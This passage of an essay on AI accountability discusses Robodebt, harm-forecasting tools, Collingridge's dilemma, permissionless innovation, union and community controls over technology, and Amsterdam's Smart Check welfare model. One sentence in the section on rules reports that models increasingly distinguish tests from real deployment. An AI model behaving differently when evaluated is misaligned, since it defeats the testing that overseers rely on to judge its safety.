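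Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much clearer case of an ignored warning. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to claim back supposed welfare overpayments. A simple automated calculation, with no machine learning, spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, had a yearly income of A$26,000. Averaging turned this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing.

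In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not comply with social security law. A royal commission reported in 2023 that cabinet had nevertheless approved the scheme on the understanding that it needed no change in the law. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

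The lawyers did not need to know how the scheme would behave after long use, since anyone who worked through the example above could see the error. But they had no power to stop the scheme. Neither did the people who would receive the debt notices, who also had no way of knowing that the lawyers' advice existed. A longer impact assessment would have helped these people little if the same officials could set it aside.

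It is harder to say how often this happens, because investigators search an organisation's files after a disaster and usually find that somebody had doubts, but nobody searches the files of projects that went well. OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to a tester and then caused no trouble, so we cannot tell whether managers should have trusted the testers' feeling or whether it only seems right in hindsight.

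The securities filings offer weak evidence from a larger set of cases. In 845 of the 1,901 cases, the company had disclosed the type of harm before the incident and did so again afterwards. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% of these incidents and made only unspecific changes after another 44%. These figures suggest that disclosing a type of risk is far from enough to prevent it, though they don't prove neglect, because a company can take sensible precautions and still have an accident.

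### Do tools for anticipating harm improve forecasts?

Several research groups have made tools to help designers think of harms before they build anything. Governments have also adopted impact assessment forms for AI, although *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that these had received little empirical evaluation. In that study, teams in a classroom each filled in one of three prominent forms for a hypothetical video chatbot. The study concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

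Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, automated part of the work of forecasting harms. Their tool makes a grid of the people a system might affect and the ways it might go wrong. For each square, it writes the start of a short story, such as one about a qualified applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects. Online workers and a language model then describe the harm that follows. The researchers examined 4,113 harms across five imagined systems. They found that the examples were sensible and relevant, and that people and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone.

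Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. Some of them worried that the tool would replace thinking up harms with reading through thousands of them. The tool also leaves out malicious use, the category in which incidents most exceeded developers' warnings. It used GPT-3 as its language model. A newer model would probably write better examples, but the researchers would still not know which harms would happen.

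In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested their tool of the same name with 42 employees of one large technology company. The tool appears beside the window where someone writes instructions for a language model, and it shows related news stories along with possible uses, affected people and harms. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then used Farsight, a simpler version or an existing written guide on another task. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

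After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.4 more harms than they had at the start. Those who used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who used the written guide showed almost no change. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, so their scores don't show whether the forecasts improved. Nobody deployed the summarisers, so it is unknown whether the longer lists missed fewer harms or contained more false alarms.

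In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead asked how well a system would have to perform to be useful and safe, and whether anyone could realistically build one that good from the available data. They studied 774 existing AI applications, 261 of them harmful, and drew up seven charts on which a team can place its idea. A use that needs near-perfect results from poor data falls in a high-risk area.

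One of their examples resembles the city's tool. Thomson Reuters sells a product that screens financial transactions for fraud, where the data are fairly clean and a person can review payments the system holds back. The company also sells Fraud Detect, which screens applications for public benefits. Saxena and colleagues place Fraud Detect in the high-risk areas because it relies on inconsistent public records and its errors take essential support away from vulnerable people. They say it caused about 600,000 people in California to lose support, and argue that the harm was predictable.

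The reasoning is persuasive, and a city could usefully go through it before signing a contract. But it is a weak test of forecasting, because Saxena and colleagues already knew how their six test cases had turned out. To test it properly, they would need to place new ideas on the charts and wait to see what happened. They describe the work as an initial step, and they too exclude deliberate misuse.

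More recent tools have the same gap. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) collects judgements from people and a language model about which harms might follow from which kinds of bias, but not records of harms that did follow. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) suggests past incidents relevant to a new product. In a test on 150 products that appeared after the period covered by its training data, GPT-4o preferred its suggestion to a simpler search's in 128 cases, but GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the system. The 21 people who tried it rated their own risk assessments more highly afterwards, but the study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not check whether similar harms later occurred with the products.

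These tools have been shown to help people think of more harms or feel better prepared, but not yet to make forecasts more accurate. To test accuracy directly, researchers would need many teams about to launch similar systems, and would give a tool to half of them at random. Every team would list the harms it expected, with a probability for each, and researchers would follow the systems for several years to count misses and false alarms. This would be possible only if the organisations using the systems had agreed beforehand to record what happened to people and to let outsiders see the records.

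## Does it follow that accountability should be settled first?

Suppose the city accepts that it cannot foresee what its fraud tool will do to people. It could still run the tool for two years, see what goes wrong, and only then appoint a claimants' panel with powers suited to the problem. Its ignorance about the effects is, if anything, a reason to wait, because it would know more by then. Gautam's recommendation to establish accountability first therefore also needs the premise that waiting makes accountability harder to establish.

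### The two halves of Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, provided that premise in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which seldom happens. Early on, people know too little to justify control, and by the time they can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Change had become difficult by the time everyone could see these effects.

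Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that over time more people have an interest in keeping the technology, and they resist control. After two years with the fraud tool, the city might have let half its investigators go and rewritten its procedures around the tool's flags. The vendor might have opened its records to win the sale, but would have little reason to do so afterwards.

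Some parts of an accountability structure cannot be added later. Nobody can reconstruct a log of investigators' time or create a comparison group two years on, for example. Other parts can wait, such as a telephone line for complaints, which costs about as much to set up in the third year as in the first. The second half of the dilemma is therefore a reason to settle records, contract terms and the right to refuse the tool early, but not everything.

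Software can be easier to reverse than a road network. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update quickly because it controlled every copy in use. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot recall a model's files once they have released them for anyone to download. Switching off a tool also doesn't undo harm it has already done, so a tenant evicted because of the city's tool would not get her flat back.

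### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought better forecasts were impossible for a new technology, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He called this property corrigibility, and considered it equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping one's options open.

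Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what this meant in practice. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones. When the cost of a correction was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money would be lost if the choice proved wrong. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all of which took years to build and needed specialised infrastructure.

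On this advice, the city might rent its tool by the month, try it in one district and keep enough investigators to process applications by hand. These precautions would make the tool easier to abandon, but would not give anyone outside the benefits office the power to force the city to do so. The government could have stopped using Robodebt's simple calculation on any day, but it kept using it for four years. An accountability structure addresses this lack of outside power. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, because outsiders with access to records may notice them sooner.

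Collingridge came close to asking for such a structure. He wanted people to keep looking for errors in a decision as long as debate about it was possible, and he distrusted experts who worked for the organisations promoting a technology. In a later book, he wrote that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto.

### When an early structure pays for itself

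A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rising cost of change. Suppose it costs the city 1 million to set up an accountability structure. If the tool then causes serious harm, putting things right costs 5 million with the structure in place and 40 million without it, because the city finds out later and has more to undo. If *p* is the chance of serious harm, the expected costs in millions are:

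With the structure: 1 + 5*p*

Without the structure: 40*p*

The two are equal when 35*p* = 1, so the structure pays for itself if the chance of serious harm is above 1 in 35, or about 2.9%. More generally, the break-even chance is the cost of the structure divided by the amount it saves when harm occurs. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Break-even chance of serious harm |
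|---|---|
| The original numbers | 2.9% |
| The structure fails in half the cases where the city needs it | 5.7% |
| The structure costs 1 million a year for five years | 14% |
| Correction without the structure costs 10 million, not 40 million | 20% |
| Correction costs 5 million with or without the structure | The structure never pays |

In the last row, the city is as ignorant about the tool's effects as before, but it gains nothing financially by acting early.

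A real city could estimate the first number, the cost of the structure, by asking what auditors, technical advisers and panel members charge. Nobody knows the other three. Incident databases don't show how likely serious harm is, because they leave out the systems that caused no trouble. The cost of correction depends on what the harm turns out to be, and the figure of 40 million also depends on how heavily the city comes to rely on the tool.

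The calculation is still useful, because the city only needs to know whether the chance of harm is well above 3%, not whether it is 10% or 30%. But the threshold is only as reliable as the 40 million figure used to calculate it. An official who thought 10 million was more realistic would put the threshold at 20%.

The calculation also adds up losses no matter who bears them. Suppose that without the structure the city would pay only 5 million of the 40 million, and applicants would bear the rest in lost homes and missed wages. The city would pay 5 million for the harm with or without the structure, so setting one up would only add 1 million to its costs. Unless liability rules moved some of the applicants' losses back to the city, it would have no financial reason to set one up, even though applicants would gain a great deal.

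Much of the structure's work in its early years would be finding signs of trouble. If the city tried to save the million by waiting for such signs before setting up the structure, it could easily take the lack of records to mean that no harm had occurred.

### The foresight needed to prepare for surprises

Croy used Collingridge's own pessimism about forecasting to argue against his remedy, corrigibility. Corrigibility costs money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes are certain to happen, but if they are rare or trivial, the money is wasted. For urgent problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be reasonable.

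Collingridge answered part of this by arguing that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. The city, for example, can check whether its contract lets it leave at a month's notice. Croy replied that knowing a system is flexible does not show that the flexibility is worth its price. He was right, and his objection also applies to the break-even calculation, since three of its four numbers are guesses.

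Croy thought most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He still recommended that at least some of the options under development be easy to correct, and that monitoring begin early. For his own subject, computer programs that teach, he proposed deciding what to monitor by asking what people value in education, such as privacy and equal opportunity. The city could do the same, because claimants already know that they would mind late rent, a false accusation or a lost home, whatever the cause.

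Parson argues that decades of experience with other technologies refute the most extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is always either too early or too late. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, for instance through exhaust fumes whose effects scientists already understand. But airlines and nuclear power stations can fail through complicated chains of events that nobody can fully predict, so their operators built in several layers of protection, in equipment, training and procedures, without knowing which failure would come. Parson considers the results a success, though he warns that a few decades without many deaths cannot prove that rare disasters are under control.

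This is good evidence that people can prepare for failures they have not foreseen, but it applies only partly to AI. Aviation and nuclear power had technically competent operators, and almost everyone agreed that accidents had to be prevented. A benefits office buying software lacks an airline's experience with failure and has less fear of it. Parson also puts AI among the hardest technologies to manage, because the name covers many different things and the harm depends heavily on how people use them.

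### Rules that fix the wrong thing

Rules can become entrenched, as can the technologies Collingridge worried about. Bengio and colleagues make this part of what they call the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. More testing before release may not help, because it doesn't reliably predict what happens in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. Bengio and colleagues' report sets out the evidence for policymakers but recommends no particular policy.

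Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, similarly warn that detailed requirements may freeze early assumptions about AI into law. They also recount the economist George Stigler's argument that companies tend to influence regulation more than the public does, because each company has more at stake than each consumer. A vendor that helped write the city's rules might well propose tests that its own tool already passes.

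The usual reply is to make early rules adjustable. Parson says that authorities must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls they adopt under uncertainty. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, see this flexibility in the EU's AI Act, which provides for "regulatory sandboxes", where developers test systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. The authority can suspend a trial if serious problems appear.

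Eguiluz and colleagues also argue from history that regulation supports innovation. Their examples show that rules can work, but not that they work when set early. The United States required rigorous trials of new drugs only after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. They report that the risk of a fatal aviation accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years, but regulators had decades of crashes to learn from.

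An accountability structure can avoid some of this danger by specifying mainly who may ask questions and act, rather than what the tool must do. If the city caps false flags among cleaners at 5%, it is guessing that cleaners are the group at risk. A rule that lets the claimants' panel see any record of how the tool produces flags would still be useful if that guess were wrong.

Even this rule could go out of date. If the city began using the flags to manage its housing waiting list, the people on that list would have no seat on the panel. The parties would need to review the membership regularly, but each review would give the city a chance to weaken the panel. One safeguard would be to make it easy to add members and powers to the panel but require the panel's consent to remove them.

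### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objects that caution has hidden drawbacks. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies without asking officials first. Unless those who want to restrict an invention make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, society should allow it and deal with any problems later. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as restricting an invention until its developers can prove it harmless. This is a demanding version of the principle, since no developer could prove that.

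Thierer's main example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. In 1982, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook warned students that sending commercial or political email over the network was illegal. Thierer thinks the people behind the restriction meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. When a technology's harms can't be foreseen, its benefits can't be either, so people don't notice when a rule keeps a useful service from being built.

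*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer's post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, describes the dilemma as an implicit case for controlling technologies early in their development. Thierer complains that scholars who call for early governance rarely provide a detailed blueprint, and Gautam's paper doesn't provide one. But Collingridge, like Thierer, wanted people to learn by trial and error. The two differ mainly over whether errors will stay easy to correct. Thierer expects people to adapt and "muddle through", while Collingridge thought a technology might become too entrenched to change.

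Thierer's objection is strongest against parts of a structure that delay or block a system. Suppose setting up the panel delays the city's tool by a year, and the tool would have saved 2 million in that time. The structure then costs 3 million in total, and the break-even chance of harm rises from 2.9% to 8.6%. The structure may also hurt small companies more than large ones. In testimony for a 2025 congressional hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer repeated the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because those with resources can get through it.

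The objection is much weaker against keeping records. Thierer would rather deal with harm after it happens, partly by enforcing existing law through the courts. But a tenant who sues the city needs evidence of what the tool did to her application, so Thierer's approach depends on someone having decided beforehand to keep records.

Thierer's opponents can also appeal to experimentation. In testimony to Congress, Richards argued that American states should be allowed to keep experimenting with their own laws because AI is at an early stage, and that law helps innovation by giving consumers the confidence to adopt new products. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats permissionless innovation as a barrier to democratic control of technology. That criticism applies to the city's tool because people who need housing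 benefit cannot opt out of the city's trial and error the way they can usually ignore a new app they dislike.

### Overseeing a tool the city should refuse

A panel that spends its meetings on how many false flags to tolerate may help make an unacceptable tool look respectable. City managers could tell critics that claimants oversee it. Genus and Stirling raise the same concern about public participation in general, asking whether it challenges a technology's direction or merely helps legitimise the technology. They warn that organisations may focus more on how to carry out a project they already favour than on whether to choose a different one.

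The break-even calculation also leaves out the option of having no tool, because it only compares the tool with a structure to the tool without one. Suppose the tool saves the city 2 million and the chance of serious harm is 30%. With the structure, the costs come to 1 million plus 30% of 5 million, so after the savings the city and its applicants together can expect to lose 0.5 million. Without it, they can expect to lose 10 million. The structure is well worth its cost if the city uses the tool, but refusing the tool would cost them nothing. Some people would also refuse it whatever the calculation showed, because they believe no city should hold back a person's rent based on a statistical resemblance.

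The city could reduce this danger by asking whether to have the tool before asking how to oversee it, and by letting the panel reject the tool at that point. Rejecting it will be harder once the city has paid the vendor and the panel members have spent months on the project. The panel also needs to be able to reject the tool after launch, since it may approve the tool in good faith and later learn that it should not have.

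### Answering for choices made now

Researchers have proposed several ways round Collingridge's dilemma since 1980. Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands, is meant to influence a technology during its design instead of judging the finished product. It brings developers together with regulators and outsiders such as insurers and campaign groups, whose support can make a technology more credible. In anticipatory governance, people explore several possible futures early on, without trying to predict which will happen.

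Responsible innovation, a theme of the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, includes this kind of anticipation. Its other aims are for innovators to listen to a wide range of people, reflect on their own purposes, and change direction in response to what they learn.

In the city's case, all this might produce a better tool, but a vendor can explore possible futures with claimants, listen to them and then carry on as before. Genus and Stirling find that writing on responsible innovation often cites Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engages with the rest of his work, and mostly neglects accountability. Some of it is openly hostile to accountability. One chapter says that accountability has "traumatic" and "infantilising" effects on innovation.

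Genus and Stirling propose to hold innovators to account for how they work now as well as for what happens later. They take a list of qualities from Collingridge: inclusion, openness, diversity, small steps, flexibility and reversibility. This avoids part of the timing problem, because before the city signs a contract, a forum could ask whether the city can leave early, which alternatives it considered and who will see the records.

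A city could answer all these questions well and still harm people, so somebody would have to watch the effects too. The qualities may also conflict with one another or with other goals. Genus and Stirling concede that small steps are hard to reconcile with the rapid, large-scale change that problems such as climate change call for.

They also point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide in advance who counts as affected, or how those people could influence a decision when others hold more power. Later researchers have struggled to answer these questions. The applicants with the most to lose from the city's tool may be the least able to hold the city accountable.

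## What have workers and communities secured before a system was built or used?

Factory workers, screenwriters and a Māori radio station have won some control over a technology before it reached them. Each had legal backing or something that the organisation they were dealing with needed. Their gains ranged from the right to hear about a plan to the power to stop it, and the difference matters most when the two sides disagree.

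### The Scandinavian data agreements

In 1971 Kristen Nygaard, who had helped invent the programming language Simula, began a project with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union. He and his colleagues first planned to study the computer systems that factories were introducing and write reports for the union. They dropped this plan when they saw that reports would not make local members better at arguing with managers. Instead, members at several factories investigated the systems their own employers were planning, and the researchers counted whatever the union then did as the project's results.

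In 1975 Norway's main union and employers' confederations signed a general agreement on computer systems. Management had to inform shop stewards early enough for them to give their views before it put a decision into effect. It had to use language that non-specialists could understand and let the stewards see the documentation. Employees could also elect a steward specifically for data systems. The agreement gave employees much of what Bovens asks of a forum, and it applied to systems that nobody had yet thought of. But stewards could not stop a system they objected to. Similarly, under Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976, an employer had to negotiate before making an important change but could decide alone if the talks failed.

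Elmqvist and colleagues, citing a 1975 account by Nygaard and Olav Terje Bergo, say that workers resisted technology less when they had influence over it. That account comes from people close to the project, and employers would also want less resistance. Researchers on later Scandinavian projects found that rights to information achieved little when the employer was choosing among systems that vendors had already designed. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, graphic workers' unions and researchers therefore designed their own tools for laying out newspaper pages.

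Participatory design has since moved away from bargaining. Meg Young (2025) observes in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* that it now tends towards improving a product for a particular setting. Participants have fewer chances to question why the product should exist, and the method often overlooks people who are affected by the product but don't use it.

### German works councils

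German employees have a stronger, statutory right. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, staff in most private workplaces with at least five employees can elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts have interpreted this to cover any equipment capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule to an ordinary spreadsheet of staff attendance.

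Suppose a German insurer wants software that decides which claim each employee handles next. Because the software logs how long each person takes, the insurer has to negotiate with its works council. They might agree which data the software may collect, who may see figures about individuals, and whether managers may use them to discipline anyone. If they cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both. If the insurer switches the software on before there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

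This is weaker than a veto, since the board can impose terms the council dislikes. But the employer gains nothing by refusing to talk. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

The right applies only where the employer could use the equipment to monitor staff. A works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop employees using ChatGPT through private accounts. The court ruled against the council in January 2024 because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts. Software that took over someone's job without recording anyone's performance would also fall outside this rule, though other parts of the act give weaker rights to consultation. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, but those that do are mostly large and employ about two-fifths of private-sector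 staff. The works council gives no say to the customers whose insurance claims the software sorts.

### The writers' contracts

When Hollywood's screenwriters bargained over AI in 2023, developers had already built the models, but studios had hardly begun to use them on scripts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of unions, negotiates a common contract with the studios' alliance, the AMPTP, usually every three years. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, stop AI text from counting as source material, and prevent anyone from training AI on members' work. The studios rejected all of this and instead offered annual meetings about advances in technology, according to a list of both sides' positions that the WGA (2023) published as talks broke down.

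The writers were unwilling to wait for the next contract. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that Mike Schur, a member of the guild's bargaining committee, said the companies might tell writers "we don't need you" before 2026. His worry is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma applied to labour, since by the time the effects of AI were clear, the writers might have had no work left to withhold.

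Hollywood writers struck for 148 days. Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* reports that, 113 days in, the studios were offering to promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI had produced part of a script. The guild rejected that offer. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* says the eventual contract provides that AI is not a writer. Under it, a studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot require them to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.

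Under the contract's most important rule, a studio that hires a writer to fix an AI-generated draft must pay that writer as the first writer of the screenplay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so they might otherwise have used AI drafts to hire writers at the lower rate. The rule removes this incentive whether AI drafts turn out to be terrible or excellent, so the guild did not have to predict how good they would become.

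The guild did not get the ban on AI training it wanted, only the right to keep arguing that existing agreements or laws already prohibit it. The studios also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI. Written By, the guild's magazine, reports that the guild met every major studio and saw no evidence that any was using AI to write scripts or giving writers AI material to work on. That is encouraging, but the guild relies partly on what studios disclose, and nobody knows what the studios would have done without the contract.

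The 2026 contract kept these protections and added a rule on training, which the WGA has published in full. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet the guild on request to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The rule applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system open to the public. On a plain reading, a studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to notify the guild. The guild can't block a licence, and the rule does not require notice before the studio grants one.

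According to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*, the talks on licensing stalled fairly quickly. The studios cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as a sign that they had no serious licensing business to share. More urgently for the guild, its health fund was running down, and television had lost 1,319 union writing jobs between 2023 and 2024. The guild obtained an estimated $280 million in new health contributions from the studios and accepted the four-year contract they wanted. The WGA (2026) announced in April that members had ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456. The writers are due to bargain over AI again in 2030, a long wait given how much the technology changed between their last two contracts.

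### A licence for Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controlled recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, that developers needed before they could build a speech recognition system. In 2018 it asked speakers of the language to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough for Te Hiku to begin building its own system.

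Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, and regards itself as the data's caretaker rather than its owner. The journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that it gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep within what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori people. When Lionbridge, an American company that supplied data for AI, sought Māori speech, Te Hiku declined to share its recordings.

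Te Hiku can therefore refuse a use that nobody had imagined when the speakers made their recordings. This kind of control is uncommon. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 AI projects in which affected people or frontline staff had a documented way to influence decisions. They most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, and less often helped develop or train the model.

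The licence protects only data that Te Hiku holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori in OpenAI's paper. Te Hiku's staff publicly asked where that speech had come from and who had agreed to its use. Te Hiku's position weakens when developers can take Māori speech from the web instead of having to ask for it.

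### City votes on surveillance technology

About two dozen American cities and counties require elected politicians to approve surveillance technology before a department acquires it. Santa Clara County in California passed the first of these ordinances in 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union has promoted a model version. Typically, a police or transport department describes what the technology does and whom it may affect, and drafts a policy for its use. Residents can comment at a public meeting, and the council then votes. If the council approves the technology, the department reports to it every year.

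The council can refuse, but outright refusals seem to be rare. There is no reliable national count. In Seattle, much of the early work under a 2017 ordinance was reviewing equipment that departments already owned, which the council approved in batches. In 2023, San Diego's privacy advisory board opposed a police plan for streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers. The council approved the plan anyway and narrowed the ordinance the next year.

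A low refusal rate could also mean that departments don't submit proposals they expect to be refused, or that they accept limits on use during the review. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare what departments first wanted with what they got, including plans they dropped.

Departments can also bypass the ordinance or get it changed. San Francisco banned its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In March 2024, voters passed a measure that lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before seeking approval, and officers may depend on it by then. Officials may also not recognise what they are buying. In a 2019 study of Seattle's ordinance, Young and two colleagues found notable cases where city employees did not realise that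 a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check closely resembles the imagined city's fraud tool. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstruct what happened.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to do the first screening instead of the caseworker. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*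 (2025) explains that officials also wanted to spare people debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose scores people can explain. The model used 15 details about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it.

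In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare. Two more meetings failed to persuade its members, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop. They argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city lacked transparency and democratic control over its algorithms. They also considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables from the model and continued.

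#### Choosing what counts as fair

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

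Whether the model was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse's figures for the original version work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

Non-Dutch applicants faced more wrongful investigations, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, correcting one of these inequalities generally worsens the other. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Benefit recipients could have made this choice about values as well as any data scientist.

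To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests on the earlier applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city then announced in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the public Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better at picking out applications to investigate.

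#### What happened in the pilot

For a few months in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to Lighthouse, the model was now 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

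More than half of the cases used in training had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks this explains the excess of flags, because the score that triggered a flag was probably set too low as a result. The city could easily have raised that score. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain than the excess of flags.

The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false flags, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The disagreement over performance is unresolved, but the one over bias may partly reflect the size of the pilot. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least this large would arise by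 chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if wrong flags were much more common.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Some team members wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The elected city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

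Outsiders could check much of this because the city had kept the records and was willing to share what it could. Privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' files, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. The method required trust and had flaws. For example, the city could not recreate exactly how it had divided its data into training and test cases.

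### What the benefit recipients foresaw

The Participation Council was right that the model might discriminate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said this was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the bias against one group could make the model unfair to others, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse later found a problem of this kind, but involving a different group. The correction had widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for.

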